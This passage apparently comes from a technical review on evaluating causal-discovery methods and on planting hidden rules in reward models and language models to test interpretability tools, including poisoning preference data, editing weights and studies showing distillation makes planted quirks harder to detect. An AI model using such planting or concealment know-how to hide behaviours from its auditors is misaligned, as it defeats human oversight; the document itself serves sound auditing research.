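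Kugler and colleagues question whether researchers should remove such clues. They point to evidence that some real data are sortable too, and ask why a method shouldn't use the pattern if it exists. They compare it to knowing the order of events, which is common in practice but usually missing from benchmarks. This is a fair argument for using a clue when there is reason to expect it in the data. But it doesn't justify leaving the clue undisclosed in a benchmark, because users then can't tell whether a method's score depends on something their own data lack.

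### Tests closer to real systems

A well-known set of measurements from human immune cells gives some idea of what happens on real data. It covers 11 proteins in 853 observations, and biologists broadly agree on 17 causal connections between them. In 2023, Reisach and colleagues ran several methods on 30 resampled versions of these data. For each resulting graph, they counted how many of the 110 ordered pairs of proteins it would give the wrong causal effect for, and how many arrows they would have to add, remove or reverse to correct it, so lower numbers are better on both measures.

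| Method | Pairs with the wrong effect | Corrections needed |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 43.7 | 11.4 |
| Sorting by variance | 45.1 | 15.5 |
| Sorting by R² | 48.1 | 14.4 |
| FGES | 48.4 | 12.8 |
| Random order | 52.6 | 16.2 |
| A graph with no arrows | 53 | 17 |

No method did well, and the differences between them were smaller than in the simulations. The R²-sortability of the full dataset was 0.82, so real data can contain this clue. But sorting by R² did only a little better than a random order. One small dataset can't show how common the clue is, and the agreed connections may be incomplete.

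In a larger test, the DREAM5 contest, teams inferred which genes regulate which from measurements of gene activity (Marbach et al., 2012). The methods were much more accurate on a simulated network than on that of the bacterium *E. coli*, and on yeast they barely did better than chance. Some of the gap may be due to incomplete answer keys, since biologists don't know every connection in a living cell and a correct prediction of an unknown one would count as an error. Even so, a method's score on the simulated network was a poor guide to how well it would do on yeast.

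Another approach is to simulate data from a real system that experts partly understand. *causalAssembly* (Göbler, Windisch and colleagues, 2023) uses 98 measurements of each of 15,581 parts from an assembly line, where machines press components together and then deform the surrounding material to hold them in place. Engineers worked out the causal connections within each of ten processes from the physics. They didn't know how the processes affect one another, except that a later process can't affect an earlier one. Göbler and colleagues therefore started with every possible arrow from earlier processes to later ones and used regression to remove those that didn't improve prediction.

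They then used the real measurements to learn how each variable is distributed given its direct causes, and generated new data one variable at a time. The new data follow the graph exactly and keep realistic nonlinear relations, and nobody had to choose weights or noise levels.

The graph is less certain than the physics behind it suggests. According to the counts in Reisach and colleagues' 2026 paper, it has 485 arrows, only 158 of them within a production station. The other 327 connect different stations, so they come from regression rather than the engineers' knowledge. This doesn't invalidate the benchmark, because the generated data do follow all 485 arrows, but it makes a good score weaker evidence about the factory itself.

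Realistic data can also contain clues. In the full assembly line, effects nearly always have more relatives than their causes; the score is 0.96, where 0.5 means no information. The score ranges from 0.68 to 0.90 for the individual stations and is 0.50 for the protein network. It is plausible that effects have more relatives in a factory, where later steps depend on many earlier ones. A method that counts relatives might therefore work well on assembly lines but be useless for proteins.

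Physical test rigs avoid simulated data. Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann described two in 2025, a computer-controlled wind tunnel and a computer-controlled light tunnel. The builders know from the design and the physics which parts affect which, and they can confirm a connection by changing one setting and watching the sensors. For example, turning up a fan should change the air pressure. The measurements contain real noise and sensor errors, but two small devices can represent only a few kinds of causal system.

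### How well would a random guess do?

A score also needs something to compare it with. Researchers usually compare a new method with older ones, but this can't show whether any of them works. Petersen (2024), in *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?*, likens this to comparing two fertilizers without an untreated plot.

Petersen's example has five variables and eight connections. One random guess at the graph had seven connections, six of them correct. Its precision, the share of reported connections that are real, was 0.86, and its recall, the share of real connections it found, was 0.75. These respectable-looking scores were the medians for 1,000 such random guesses.

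The scores are high because five variables form only ten pairs, and eight of them are connected. If a guess places its connections at random, ignoring direction, then on average

precision = true connections / possible connections = 8/10 = 0.80

recall = guessed connections / possible connections = 7/10 = 0.70

The same formulas apply to graphs of any size, so the problem isn't limited to small ones. They also imply that no single precision value is good for every graph. If only 5% of a graph's pairs are connected, a precision of 0.50 would be ten times better than chance.

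Specificity is a misleading measure in sparse graphs, as it was for the improved Granger method on NetSim. Guessing the same number of connections at random would have given a specificity within about one percentage point of that method's, but would have found only about 7% of the real connections instead of 30%.

Exact formulas are not available for every measure, but researchers can always generate random graphs and score them. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) compares each graph from its new method with a random graph that has the same number of arrows, and reports how often the random graph is at least as close to the true graph. Matching the number of arrows matters because some measures improve when a method simply reports fewer or more of them. The new method did much better than the random graphs in every setting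 tested.

Random guessing sets a minimum score but doesn't reveal shortcuts. Sortnregress would easily beat random guessing on the 2021 simulations, and so would any method that used the same clue. Ruling out a shortcut requires a baseline that uses only that shortcut.

### Checking for shortcuts

Simulations are still useful. The evidence against NOTEARS came from simulations, and it is convincing because the correct graph was known and only the units had changed. Simulations can also show where a method begins to fail. Kugler and colleagues made the noise gradually more Gaussian until DirectLiNGAM stopped working, and added arrows until FLOP did too. A failure on simulated data that meet a method's assumptions is good evidence of a weakness. Success is harder to interpret, because the method may have found the causes or may have found a pattern left by how the researchers generated the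 data.

Tests on reward models with planted rules can give away their answers in the same way. Suppose experimenters want to test whether a tool can find a planted bonus for answers that open with "Sure". They add the word to exactly half of the test responses and leave every other opening at its natural rate. A short script could then find the rule by picking the opening whose frequency is closest to 50%, without using the reward model's scores.

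Such a script would serve the same purpose as sortnregress. If it finds the rule, a tool's success on the same responses is weak evidence that the tool can interpret a reward model. The experimenters could fix this problem by adding several other openings that earn no bonus to half of the responses as well, then running the script again. They would still need to look for other clues, including any that training leaves inside the model.

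## Choosing a decision rule and planting it in a reward model

Anyone who builds a planted-rule test must choose a rule and a way to plant it in the model. The planting method limits which tools the test can cover and how precisely the evaluator knows the right answer.

### Five ways to plant a rule

| Method | Precision of the answer key | Tools it can test | How natural the model is |
|---|---|---|---|
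| Add a bonus outside the network | Exact, if a program can detect the attribute | Black-box only | Ordinary network with an unusually uniform bonus |
| Relabel preference pairs | Exact labels, but the learned rule needs measuring | Black-box and white-box | Fairly natural: real answers, some odd labels |
| Fine-tune a finished model on examples of the rule | Exact examples, but the learned rule needs measuring | Black-box and white-box | Less natural, because the rule comes last and in concentrated form |
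| Mix altered examples into the original training data | Exact examples, but the learned rule needs measuring | Black-box and white-box | The most natural of the five |
| Write the rule into the weights | Exact edit, but often an uneven effect on real responses | Black-box, and white-box with care | Unnatural |

Adding a bonus outside the network, as Wang and colleagues did, takes only a few lines of code. The evaluator can choose any value of b and can switch the bonus off to get a perfect clean model. But the network itself doesn't change, so this method can't test white-box tools. A white-box tool that reported the rule would be raising a false alarm.

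Relabelling changes which answer in a pair counts as preferred and leaves the text unchanged. Szablewski and colleagues swapped the labels in their language models' preference data wherever only the rejected answer showed the quirk, but abandoned the method after early experiments. It works only for quirks that already appear in the data, and a swapped label can teach the model to prefer a less helpful or less safe answer. Both problems should be smaller for a common opening such as "Sure", especially if the evaluator relabels only pairs of similar quality.

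Fine-tuning a finished model takes little compute and doesn't require the original training data. Szablewski and colleagues needed only 368 preference pairs to give a finished language model a fixation on submarines. When they instead mixed the quirk into the model's original preference training, they had to train on about 385,000 pairs. But brief training on a single rule can leave traces that an ordinary bias would not.

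Evaluators can also adjust the strength of a fine-tuned rule afterwards. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang and colleagues blend the weights of the original and fine-tuned models:

blended weights = (1 − m) × original weights + m × fine-tuned weights

Setting m to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1 gives the full planted model. They used this on language models to keep the planted models closer to the originals. The same method could turn one reward model training run into a series of models with weaker and stronger rules. The evaluator would have to measure the bonus in each model, because it may not grow in proportion to m.

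Mixing altered examples into the original data most resembles how a reward model picks up an ordinary bias, since the model learns the rule alongside everything else. Szablewski and colleagues rewrote preferred answers in the original data, rewrote answers from another dataset, or had a language model generate new pairs. Altered pairs made up less than 2.5% of the training set in every case. This method requires the original data and a full training run. Publicly released reward models with poisoned training data, such as the one in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, save that work. But tool designers may already know the rules planted in these models, and a matching clean model may not exist.

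### Writing a rule into the weights

The most exact way to build a rule into a network is to compile it. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The evaluator then knows what every part of the network does. But the paper calls it unlikely that anyone will ever compile a full language model this way, so a compiled model is better suited to checking whether a tool works at all than whether it works on a full language model.

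A more practical option is to edit the last layer of an existing reward model. The score is w·h plus a constant, where h is the internal state and w the layer's weights. Suppose that opening with "Sure" moves the state in a direction u. Replacing w with w + βu then adds a bonus of

β × (the distance that "Sure" moves the state along u)

If the average distance is 4, setting β to 0.25 gives an average bonus of 1. But if the distance varies from 2 to 6 between responses, the bonus varies from 0.5 to 1.5. Anything else that moves the state along u also changes the score.

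Attempts to remove biases suggest that such side effects can be large. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) estimated the directions associated with several flaws in legal and policy answers, such as missing caveats, and subtracted them from the last layer. The directions overlapped, so *HARVE* had to treat them as a group. In the smallest of its eight reward models, the edit raised accuracy on hard chat comparisons from 26% to 50% but lowered it on code from 44% to 37%. An edit meant to plant a rule could have equally broad effects. One safeguard, used in *BiasReducer* (2026), is to choose the size of the edit by how much it changes the scores, subject to a fixed limit on lost accuracy.

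Some reward models allow narrower edits. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), the score is a weighted sum of the active sparse features. Multiplying the weight of one safety-related feature raised the scores of safety-related responses and left other scores largely unchanged.

Some white-box tools can detect these edits more easily than others. Changing only the last layer leaves every earlier activation unchanged, so a tool that compares those activations in the planted and clean models will find no difference, while one that compares the models' last layers will find the edit immediately. A sparse autoencoder tool has an unfair advantage if the evaluator wrote the rule using the tool's features.

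### How much relabelling produces how large a bonus

Take pairs of answers that are identical except that one opens with "Sure", and suppose annotators have no preference between them. "Sure" then wins half the pairs. Now choose a random share q of the pairs and label "Sure" as the winner in all of them. Its overall share of wins becomes

p = q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2

The answers are otherwise equal, so the difference between their scores is just the bonus b. The average Bradley-Terry loss is

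L(b) = −p log σ(b) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(b))

The slope of this loss is σ(b) − p, so the loss is lowest when σ(b) = p. Solving for b gives

b = ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln((1 + q) / (1 − q))

Relabelling 10% of the pairs gives a 55% preference for "Sure" and a learned bonus of about 0.20. Relabelling 50% gives a 75% preference and a bonus of about 1.10. A bonus of 1 requires relabelling about 46%.

"Relabelling 10%" can mean two things. In this calculation, "Sure" had already won half of the pairs chosen for relabelling, so only 5% of all labels change. If the evaluator switched 10% of all labels from the other answer to "Sure", the preference would be 60% and the bonus about 0.41. Reporting the final split of the labels avoids the confusion.

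If every label favours "Sure", a larger bonus always fits slightly better, so no finite bonus minimises the loss and the size of the learned bonus depends on when training stops. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes more generally that a model of this kind can approach perfectly consistent preferences by scaling up the rewards.

The share of the dataset that the evaluator alters is also a poor measure of the dose. A pair affects the bonus only if exactly one of its answers opens with "Sure", because otherwise the bonus cancels. Suppose a dataset of 100,000 pairs contains 1,000 such pairs, with the "Sure" answer preferred in half of them, and the evaluator adds 500 more that all favour "Sure". The new pairs make up about 0.5% of the data, but the "Sure" answer is now preferred in 1,000 of the 1,500 relevant pairs, which implies a bonus of about 0.69.

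### Why real training misses the calculated bonus

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured how reward models respond to different amounts of training data that favors formatted answers. They removed all examples with bold text or lists from a preference dataset, then added a small number of pairs in which only the preferred answer had this formatting. They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 pairs of answers that differed only in formatting. The table gives the share of test pairs in which the formatted answer scored higher.

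| Altered pairs added | Bold text | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

Altering less than 1% of the data was enough to create a strong preference, probably because no other examples of the formatting remained to dilute the effect. Across the same doses, the preference for lists rose sharply at the smallest and then levelled off, while most of the increase for bold text came at the largest. With 200 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points, so the small steps may be noise, but the overall difference between lists and bold text is too large to be.

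Zhang and colleagues counted a win whenever the formatted answer scored higher, by however little, so these percentages are not the preference probabilities in the Bradley-Terry formula. A constant bonus of 0.20 would produce a win in every test pair, although it corresponds to a preference probability of only 55%. A win rate of 77.5% therefore doesn't measure the size of the bonus, but it does show that the model had not learned a constant one, because lists failed to raise the score in more than a fifth of the pairs.

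A reward model can even learn a preference that is the opposite of what a simple count of its training labels would suggest. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports on a model whose preferred training examples averaged 623 tokens (word pieces), while the rejected ones averaged 707. On a separate benchmark, the model's scores still rose with length, with a correlation of 0.53. Part of this correlation may reflect genuine quality, or preferences that the underlying language model already had.

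The calculation also assumes the answers are otherwise equally good. Suppose the "Sure" answer is two points worse, so that annotators choose it 12% of the time. Relabelling a random 10% of such pairs raises this to 21%, which corresponds to a bonus of 0.66. If the "Sure" answer is two points better, the same relabelling corresponds to a bonus of only 0.12. No constant bonus fits both cases, and the model may learn that "Sure" matters more in poor answers.

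An evaluator who wants a constant bonus can avoid this problem by generating the labels from scores. An existing reward model scores both answers, a program adds b to the score of any answer that opens with "Sure", and the label is drawn at random from the resulting Bradley-Terry probability. The labels then follow the intended rule at every level of quality. The trained model may still deviate from the rule if training ended too early or if the model learned a broader attribute than the opening word.

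### Choosing the rule

#### Surface cues and abstract attributes

A program can detect the word "Sure" almost without error. An abstract attribute such as flattery needs a human or a language model to judge it, and their mistakes become part of the training data. Suppose the labels should favour flattering answers 75% of the time, but the judge picks the wrong answer as the flattering one in 10% of pairs. The labels then favour flattering answers only 70% of the time, and the bonus falls from 1.10 to about 0.85.

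*Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) describes a way to check such labels. One judge scores each response knowing the criterion, and another scores the same response without knowing it. Comparing their scores helps show whether the criterion matters for a given prompt and whether it explains why one answer in a pair beats the other. This helps remove pairs in which the flattering answer wins simply because it is better.

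#### Single conditions and interactions

The rule "add 1 if the response opens with 'Sure'" has a single condition. "Add 1 if it opens with 'Sure' and the user asked for code" is an interaction, because the effect of the word depends on the prompt. If 10% of prompts ask for code, the average effect of "Sure" across all prompts is 0.1. If the rule also subtracts 1 for "Sure" on an equal number of other prompts, the average effect is zero, and a tool that measures only averages will miss the rule. The decision trees of Zhong and colleagues contain more complicated interactions.

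A tool may reveal a conditional rule only when the test material meets the rule's condition. *Diff Mining* (2026) examined a language model with 52 planted false beliefs about what reward models prefer, including that they favour colour words in Spanish-language responses. The method found colour words when it was run on Spanish or multilingual text. An evaluator who plants such a rule should decide in advance whether the tool will be given suitable examples or must find them.

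#### Strength and frequency

Whether a bonus is large depends on how much the model's scores usually differ between two answers to the same prompt. A bonus of 1 is large if the typical difference is 0.5 and small if it is 10. Dividing the bonus by the standard deviation of these differences makes rules in different reward models easier to compare.

How often the attribute appears matters separately from the size of its bonus. If 2% of responses contain the attribute, a tool run on 500 responses has only about ten examples. An attribute that appears in nearly every response causes a similar difficulty, because few responses lack it.

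#### Overlap with existing preferences

Reward models have preferences before anyone plants a rule. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and language model judges preferred structured responses 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time. A tool that reports "the model likes lists" could therefore be right about a planted list rule without having detected it.

A reward model may already favor or penalize "Sure" before the evaluator plants a rule about it. Zhang and colleagues tested several existing models on pairs that differed only in affirmative wording. FsfairX-Llama-3-8B scored the affirmative version higher in 59.5% of pairs, but ArmoRM-Llama3-8B did so in only 28.5%. Suppose a model starts with a penalty of 0.5 for "Sure" and the evaluator adds a bonus of 0.5. The two cancel, so a tool that reports no preference is correct about the model, but it would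 be marked wrong if the answer key listed only the planted bonus. The key should give both the planted change and the total effect.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) tested whether a method could recover principles from preference data, using three synthetic datasets whose rules were deliberately chosen to agree with a language model's existing preferences, oppose them or be unrelated to them. The same division would work for reward models. Unrelated rules give the clearest ground truth, while opposing rules show whether a tool reports what the model does or what a reader would expect it to do.

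#### Correlated cues

Sometimes several descriptions fit the training data equally well. If every answer that opens with "Sure" also has an agreeable tone, and no other answer does, the model can give the whole bonus to the word or to the tone, or split it between them. If the two also always occur together in the test responses, no black-box tool can tell which of these the model learned without writing new responses.

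High accuracy on the training data doesn't show which cue the model uses. In an experiment in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024), GPT-4o rewrote a chosen share of the answer pairs, putting the better answer in one style and the worse answer in another. When every pair had this bias, all the models reached more than 99% accuracy on the training data, which they could have done by following style, quality or both. The experiment therefore included a test set with the opposite bias.

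It is better to separate the cues during training. For the "Sure" rule, the evaluator can add some pairs in which "Of course" wins half the time and others in which an answer with "Sure" later in the text wins half the time. Careful editing can keep some cues constant even for abstract attributes. When Liu and colleagues had a language model introduce one flaw into each of 784 professional answers, the flawed versions averaged only 1% longer than the originals.

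The test should include some correlated features, because ordinary reward models have them too. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias can shift the pressure onto another, which requires a reward model to rely on several correlated features at once. Planting two correlated rules in the same model would test whether a tool finds both or attributes the model's behavior to only one. If the evaluator can't separate the cues, the answer key should be written before the tool runs and list every description that counts as correct.

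### A set of rules for testing

Testing a tool on one rule can show that it works on that rule, but not where it starts to fail. The following set of rules varies an easy case, much as NetSim does. The bonus sizes assume a model in which 1.1 is large compared with the usual differences in reward between answers.

| Rule | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Add 1.1 if the response opens with "Sure" | An easy case: strong, common and visible |
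| Add 0.2 if it opens with "Sure" | A weak effect |
| Add 1.1 for an opening that only 2% of responses have | A rare attribute |
| Add 1.1 for "Sure", but only if the user asked for code | An interaction with the prompt |
| Subtract 1.1 for a numbered list | A conflict with a common existing preference |
| Add 1.1 if the response admits uncertainty | An abstract attribute |
| Add 0.55 for "Sure" and 0.55 for an exclamation mark that usually follows it | Two correlated cues |

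Evaluators can test black-box tools on the whole set of rules with little effort by adding bonuses outside the network. The success of white-box tools can depend on the training method, so it makes sense to test them with at least the easiest rule planted in two ways.

Someone outside the design team should also choose some of the rules in the set and keep them secret until the tool has produced its final output. Otherwise the designers may tune the tool to the set, even unintentionally.

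Many tools rely on a language model trained on text about the well-known biases, so it may easily guess "Sure", bold text or lists. Wang and colleagues did not tell the model that proposed their hypotheses that they were looking for reward model biases, to avoid steering it towards familiar ones. An arbitrary hidden rule, such as a bonus for naming a colour in the second sentence, is much harder to guess.

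## Checking what the model learned and whether training exposed the rule

Before running any tool, evaluators should check that the model learned the planted rule and that training hasn't made the rule artificially easy to find.

### Four checks on the learned rule

These checks need only the planted model, a clean model and some new answers.

| Check | Comparison for the "Sure" rule | Sign of a problem |
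|---|---|---|
| The effect appears when the condition is met | The same answers with and without "Sure" at the start | The average rise is far from b, or only some answers gain |
| The effect vanishes when the condition is removed | Openings such as "Of course" and "Well", and "Sure" later in the answer | These raise the score too |
| The effect keeps its strength on new prompts | Subjects and writing styles that the training data lacked | The bonus shrinks |
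| Other abilities stay intact | Ordinary pairs in which neither answer opens with "Sure" | The planted model picks the better answer less often than the clean one |

The first check also gives the size of the bonus:

learned bonus = average rise in the planted model − average rise in the clean model

If "Sure" raises the score by 0.9 in the planted model and lowers it by 0.2 in the clean one, training added 1.1. If the rise varies between answers with a standard deviation of 0.5, testing 400 answers estimates the planted model's average rise to within about 0.05. The evaluator should also report how much the bonus varies, because a bonus of 2.2 in half the answers and none in the rest would average 1.1 too.

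Language models should also be compared with their behaviour before training. Szablewski and colleagues gave each of their models with a planted quirk 435 prompts on the subject of that quirk. One quirk was to mention submarines in answers about military matters. The OLMo model did this in 21% of such answers before training and 75 to 81% afterwards. A preference for Italian food appeared in 3% of answers before training and 9 to 15% afterwards.

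They also tried 1,000 prompts on other subjects, and the quirks appeared in 0.14% of answers on average. This rules out a model that mentions submarines everywhere, but unrelated prompts are an easy test. A reward model that favours every polite opening, instead of only the planted one, would pass a similar test if the answers opened with plain statements. Answers that open with a near miss such as "Of course" are more likely to reveal the error.

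In *How to train your model organism*, Wang and colleagues trained language models to answer medical questions differently depending on a patient's age, gender or race, then tested them on matched cases in which only that detail changed. The biased answer was medically correct in half of the training examples that called for it. The model could have learned simply to answer correctly if the biased answer had always been correct, and would have lost too much medical accuracy if it had always been wrong.

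A rule can also be simpler in practice than its written form. The same team re-examined 80 of the models that Zhong and colleagues had trained to follow decision trees about buying cars. For ten of the twenty depth-two trees, a single field reproduced every decision on the 100 test examples. One depth-three tree depended only on whether the car was used, and all nine methods the team tried recovered it perfectly.

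The same thing could happen with a bonus for "Sure" that applies only when the user asks for code. If nearly all the test prompts ask for code, a tool can do well without detecting the condition. Evaluators can check for this by finding the best rule with a single condition and measuring how well it predicts the scores in the test.

### When the model learns politeness instead

Suppose an evaluator trains only the last layer of a reward model, using pairs of answers that differ in two ways. The first answer opens with "Sure" and has a polite tone, and the second has neither feature. The labels favour the first answer 75% of the time, which implies a total bonus of 1.10 for the two features together.

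Let the word "Sure" move the model's internal state by one unit in one direction, and let the polite tone move it by k units in a second, perpendicular direction. Each training step changes the weights in proportion to these movements, so the weight on tone grows k times as fast. That weight also acts on a movement k times as large. The bonus therefore divides as follows:

share for the word = 1 / (1 + k²)

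share for the tone = k² / (1 + k²)

If k is 2, the polite tone adds 0.88 to the reward and the word adds only 0.22. The model mostly rewards politeness because its internal state happens to represent politeness more strongly than the word.

Suppose the answer key still reads "opening with 'Sure' adds 1.1". The grader then marks a tool wrong for reporting "a polite tone adds about 0.9", even though that is nearly right about the model. Another tool gets full marks for guessing "Sure" because the word appears on lists of familiar biases. But its description predicts that adding "Sure" to an already polite answer raises the score by 1.1, when the actual rise is 0.22.

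The second check would reveal this error, because polite answers that open with "Of course" would also gain about 0.88. The evaluator could then retrain the model with pairs that separate the word from the tone or, before running any tool, rewrite the key to describe what the model learned.

### The same problem in graph neural networks

Researchers who explain graph neural networks ran into this problem several years ago. These networks make predictions about things joined by links, such as the atoms in a molecule. In a common test, researchers attach small shapes to a random graph and train a network to recognise the points that belong to them. One popular shape is a "house", a square with a triangle on top. An explanation tool passes if it highlights the house.

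*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber et al., 2021) argues that comparing a tool's output to the planted shape fails when the network doesn't use that shape. A tool that correctly describes such a network will highlight something else and get a lower score.

In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021), the house led to the correct prediction almost every time, but for several types of point, so did the square or the triangle alone. A network that had learned to look for triangles would therefore have done well without using the whole house. The paper's remedy is to find the most compact candidate shape that leads to the correct prediction and use it as the answer key. Evaluators of reward models could similarly test several descriptions, such as "polite opening" and "one-word opening", against the measured changes in score.

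Later work repeated the warning. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for these tools, notes that it isn't always clear whether a model used the supposed ground truth. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adds that a poorly trained network may make its predictions for entirely different reasons, and that in some existing datasets a randomly chosen point or link can match the answer key. It kept planted answers but generated better test data.

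There is also evidence that the problem isn't universal. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) scored tools on three datasets with planted answers, both on agreement with the planted answer and on whether the highlighted part was necessary and sufficient for the network's prediction. The second score requires no answer key. The two scores were strongly correlated, so the planted answer was probably a reasonable guide to what the networks used on these datasets. An evaluator can run the four checks to see whether this holds for a particular reward model.

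### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

A model that learns exactly the intended rule can still be a poor test if training made the rule too conspicuous. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 language models fine-tuned on narrow material, including false facts about baking cakes, risky financial advice and a game about a secret word.

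The method requires the models from before and after fine-tuning, but none of the training data. Minder and colleagues ran both models on 10,000 unrelated web texts and subtracted the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens. They averaged the differences over all the texts, then translated the averages into words with methods such as the logit lens. They also added the averages to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generated text. For one cake-baking model, the top words included "Culinary", and with the averages added, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a method for baking cakes.

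An AI investigator with these results and five prompts identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. Without the results, the best investigator did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The results were about as useful when the comparison model was an earlier version without chat training. The effects of narrow fine-tuning were therefore detectable even alongside the much broader changes from chat training.

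Minder and colleagues think the cause is overfitting. Every example in a narrow dataset shares a subject, so a model can reduce its training loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lay along the average difference δ with the original model's:

new activation = fine-tuned activation − its part along δ + the original's part along δ

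All three tested models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary web text, as the overfitting explanation implies. The third became slightly worse, but replacing other directions harmed it similarly.

This explanation may apply less to reward models. A subject that both answers share adds roughly the same amount to both scores and cancels out of the Bradley-Terry loss, so a reward model gains little by representing it constantly. This is an inference, but tests on language models partly support it. When Wang and colleagues looked for these traces in other cake-baking models, 23 to 25% of the top words were relevant in models that had learned from synthetic documents, and almost none were relevant in models that had learned from preference pairs. However, training on pairs does not always leave fewer traces. In models with a preference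 for Italian food, and no unrelated data in the mix, 4.6% of the top words were relevant after training on documents and 5.5% after training on pairs.

### Does mixing in other data help?

Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data should make a constant representation of the subject less useful. Minder and colleagues added varying amounts of web text to a fixed set of 40,000 documents containing false facts. Even a tenth as much web text weakened the traces substantially, and with equal amounts, no investigator's average grade was higher than the grade for naming the general subject. However, the models, particularly the Llama model, also learned the false facts less well, so some of the improvement may have come from planting a weaker quirk.

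Szablewski and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by adjusting the training until the quirk appeared about equally often with and without other data mixed in. For the cake-baking facts in OLMo, preference training took about 6,750 quirk examples with mixing and 2,700 without. They then looked for the quirk with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Mixing in an equal amount of other data made the quirk clearly harder to find in two of eight comparisons and clearly easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four.

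Mixing in other data can also visibly change a model's output. In the medical models, Wang and colleagues found that adding chat data made the written reasoning less like the original model's in all six comparisons. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning was in bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. The researchers advise against mixing in chat data without another reason to do so. For a reward model, ordinary preference pairs are the natural choice, but evaluators would have to measure whether adding them hides the rule.

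### One quirk, seven training methods

*The Model Organism Lottery* provides the broadest evidence on how training affects interpretability tools. Szablewski and colleagues built 61 language models with planted quirks from OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models of about a billion parameters each. The quirks were false facts about cakes, a preference for Italian food and a fixation on submarines.

Six of the seven methods further train a finished model on example conversations, synthetic documents that contain the quirk, or preference pairs, each with or without unrelated data. The seventh, integrated training, puts the quirk into the model's original preference training.

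The researchers matched the quirk rates within each group, nearly always to within six percentage points of the integrated model. They also showed an AI investigator ordinary answers from each model, and it rarely guessed the quirk. It guessed correctly much more often for the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so the researchers left submarine models of that kind out of the main results.

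They then tried four main tools: activation oracles, the logit lens, steering (adding the activation difference while the model writes), and the Jacobian lens (a version of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers). To estimate how often a judge would report a quirk that wasn't there, they had the judge for one quirk grade models that had a different quirk. They also tried sparse autoencoders, but on unrelated prompts only one of twelve models scored above this noise level.

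The table gives results for the OLMo submarine models. The last column is the total probability that the logit lens assigned to submarine-related words when applied to the difference between the planted model's last-layer activations and a comparison model's.

| Training method | Military answers that mention submarines | Probability on related words |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated preference training | 80.5% | 0.034 |
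| Preference pairs, mixed | 77.5% | 0.095 |
| Preference pairs, unmixed | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| Conversations, mixed | 76.6% | 0.162 |
| Conversations, unmixed | 75.2% | 0.687 |

The models mention submarines about equally often, but the highest probability is 20 times the lowest. The comparison model was also essential, because the probability stayed below 0.001 in every layer tested when the logit lens was applied to the planted models' activations alone.

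No method was consistently the easiest to interpret. The rankings changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Training the cake-baking models on the same data in a different order made little difference, so random variation in training probably doesn't explain the spread. However, submarine models trained on fully synthetic examples were harder to interpret than those trained on examples adapted from existing datasets.

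Activation oracles and steering usually had their lowest or second-lowest success on models made with integrated training, although the logit lens did well on the integrated Italian food model. The low scores may be because integrated training changes much more than the quirk. If the comparison model comes from before that training, the activation difference includes all the other changes. A clean model given the same training without the quirk would make a fairer comparison.

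Distillation made the quirks even harder to find. The researchers used planted models as teachers and trained a clean model of the other type on their answers, adjusting the training to match how often the quirk appeared. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these students, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. For students whose teachers had learned from preference pairs, the rate was only 5.6%.

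Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained models are easy to interpret partly because their training data has an unnatural style. A distilled student model learns the quirk only from its teacher's ordinary answers, so it doesn't pick up that style. This makes distillation an alternative to integrated training that takes little compute.

Something similar should be possible with reward models, although this is an inference. A planted reward model could label ordinary pairs of answers, and a new reward model could learn from those labels. The new model would also learn the planted model's mistakes, such as a bonus for politeness, and could add its own. An evaluator would therefore have to repeat the four checks on the new model.

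The models in this study were small and their quirks harmless, so the exact ratios may not apply elsewhere.

### Damage from training and the logit lens

Fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways that the rate of the planted behaviour doesn't reveal. Wang and colleagues therefore propose comparing each planted language model with the original on several other measures:

- **General knowledge:** accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.
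- **Chat quality:** the score on MT-Bench, where another language model grades the answers.
- **Natural reasoning:** how often a judge can tell the planted model's solutions to maths problems from the original's. A judge who can't tell them apart is right 50% of the time.
- **Natural activations:** the share of words related to the fine-tuning that appear in the activation differences, following Minder and colleagues.

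The team applied these measures to the 80 decision-tree models, which had learned to answer only yes or no. The models' chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original's, and the judge recognised their reasoning about 77% of the time. The team then retrained every model on preference pairs, requiring it to follow its decision tree at least 95% of the time. The retrained models were much closer to the original, and the judge recognised their reasoning only about 55% of the time.

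The more a model's general knowledge and chat quality recovered, the more the logit lens tended to improve at revealing its rule. Less damaged models might be expected to be harder to interpret, since they have fewer oddities to notice. Changes in the four measures explained 25% of the variation in the logit lens's improvement, on top of what tree depth explained. Most of the other tools showed no reliable link.

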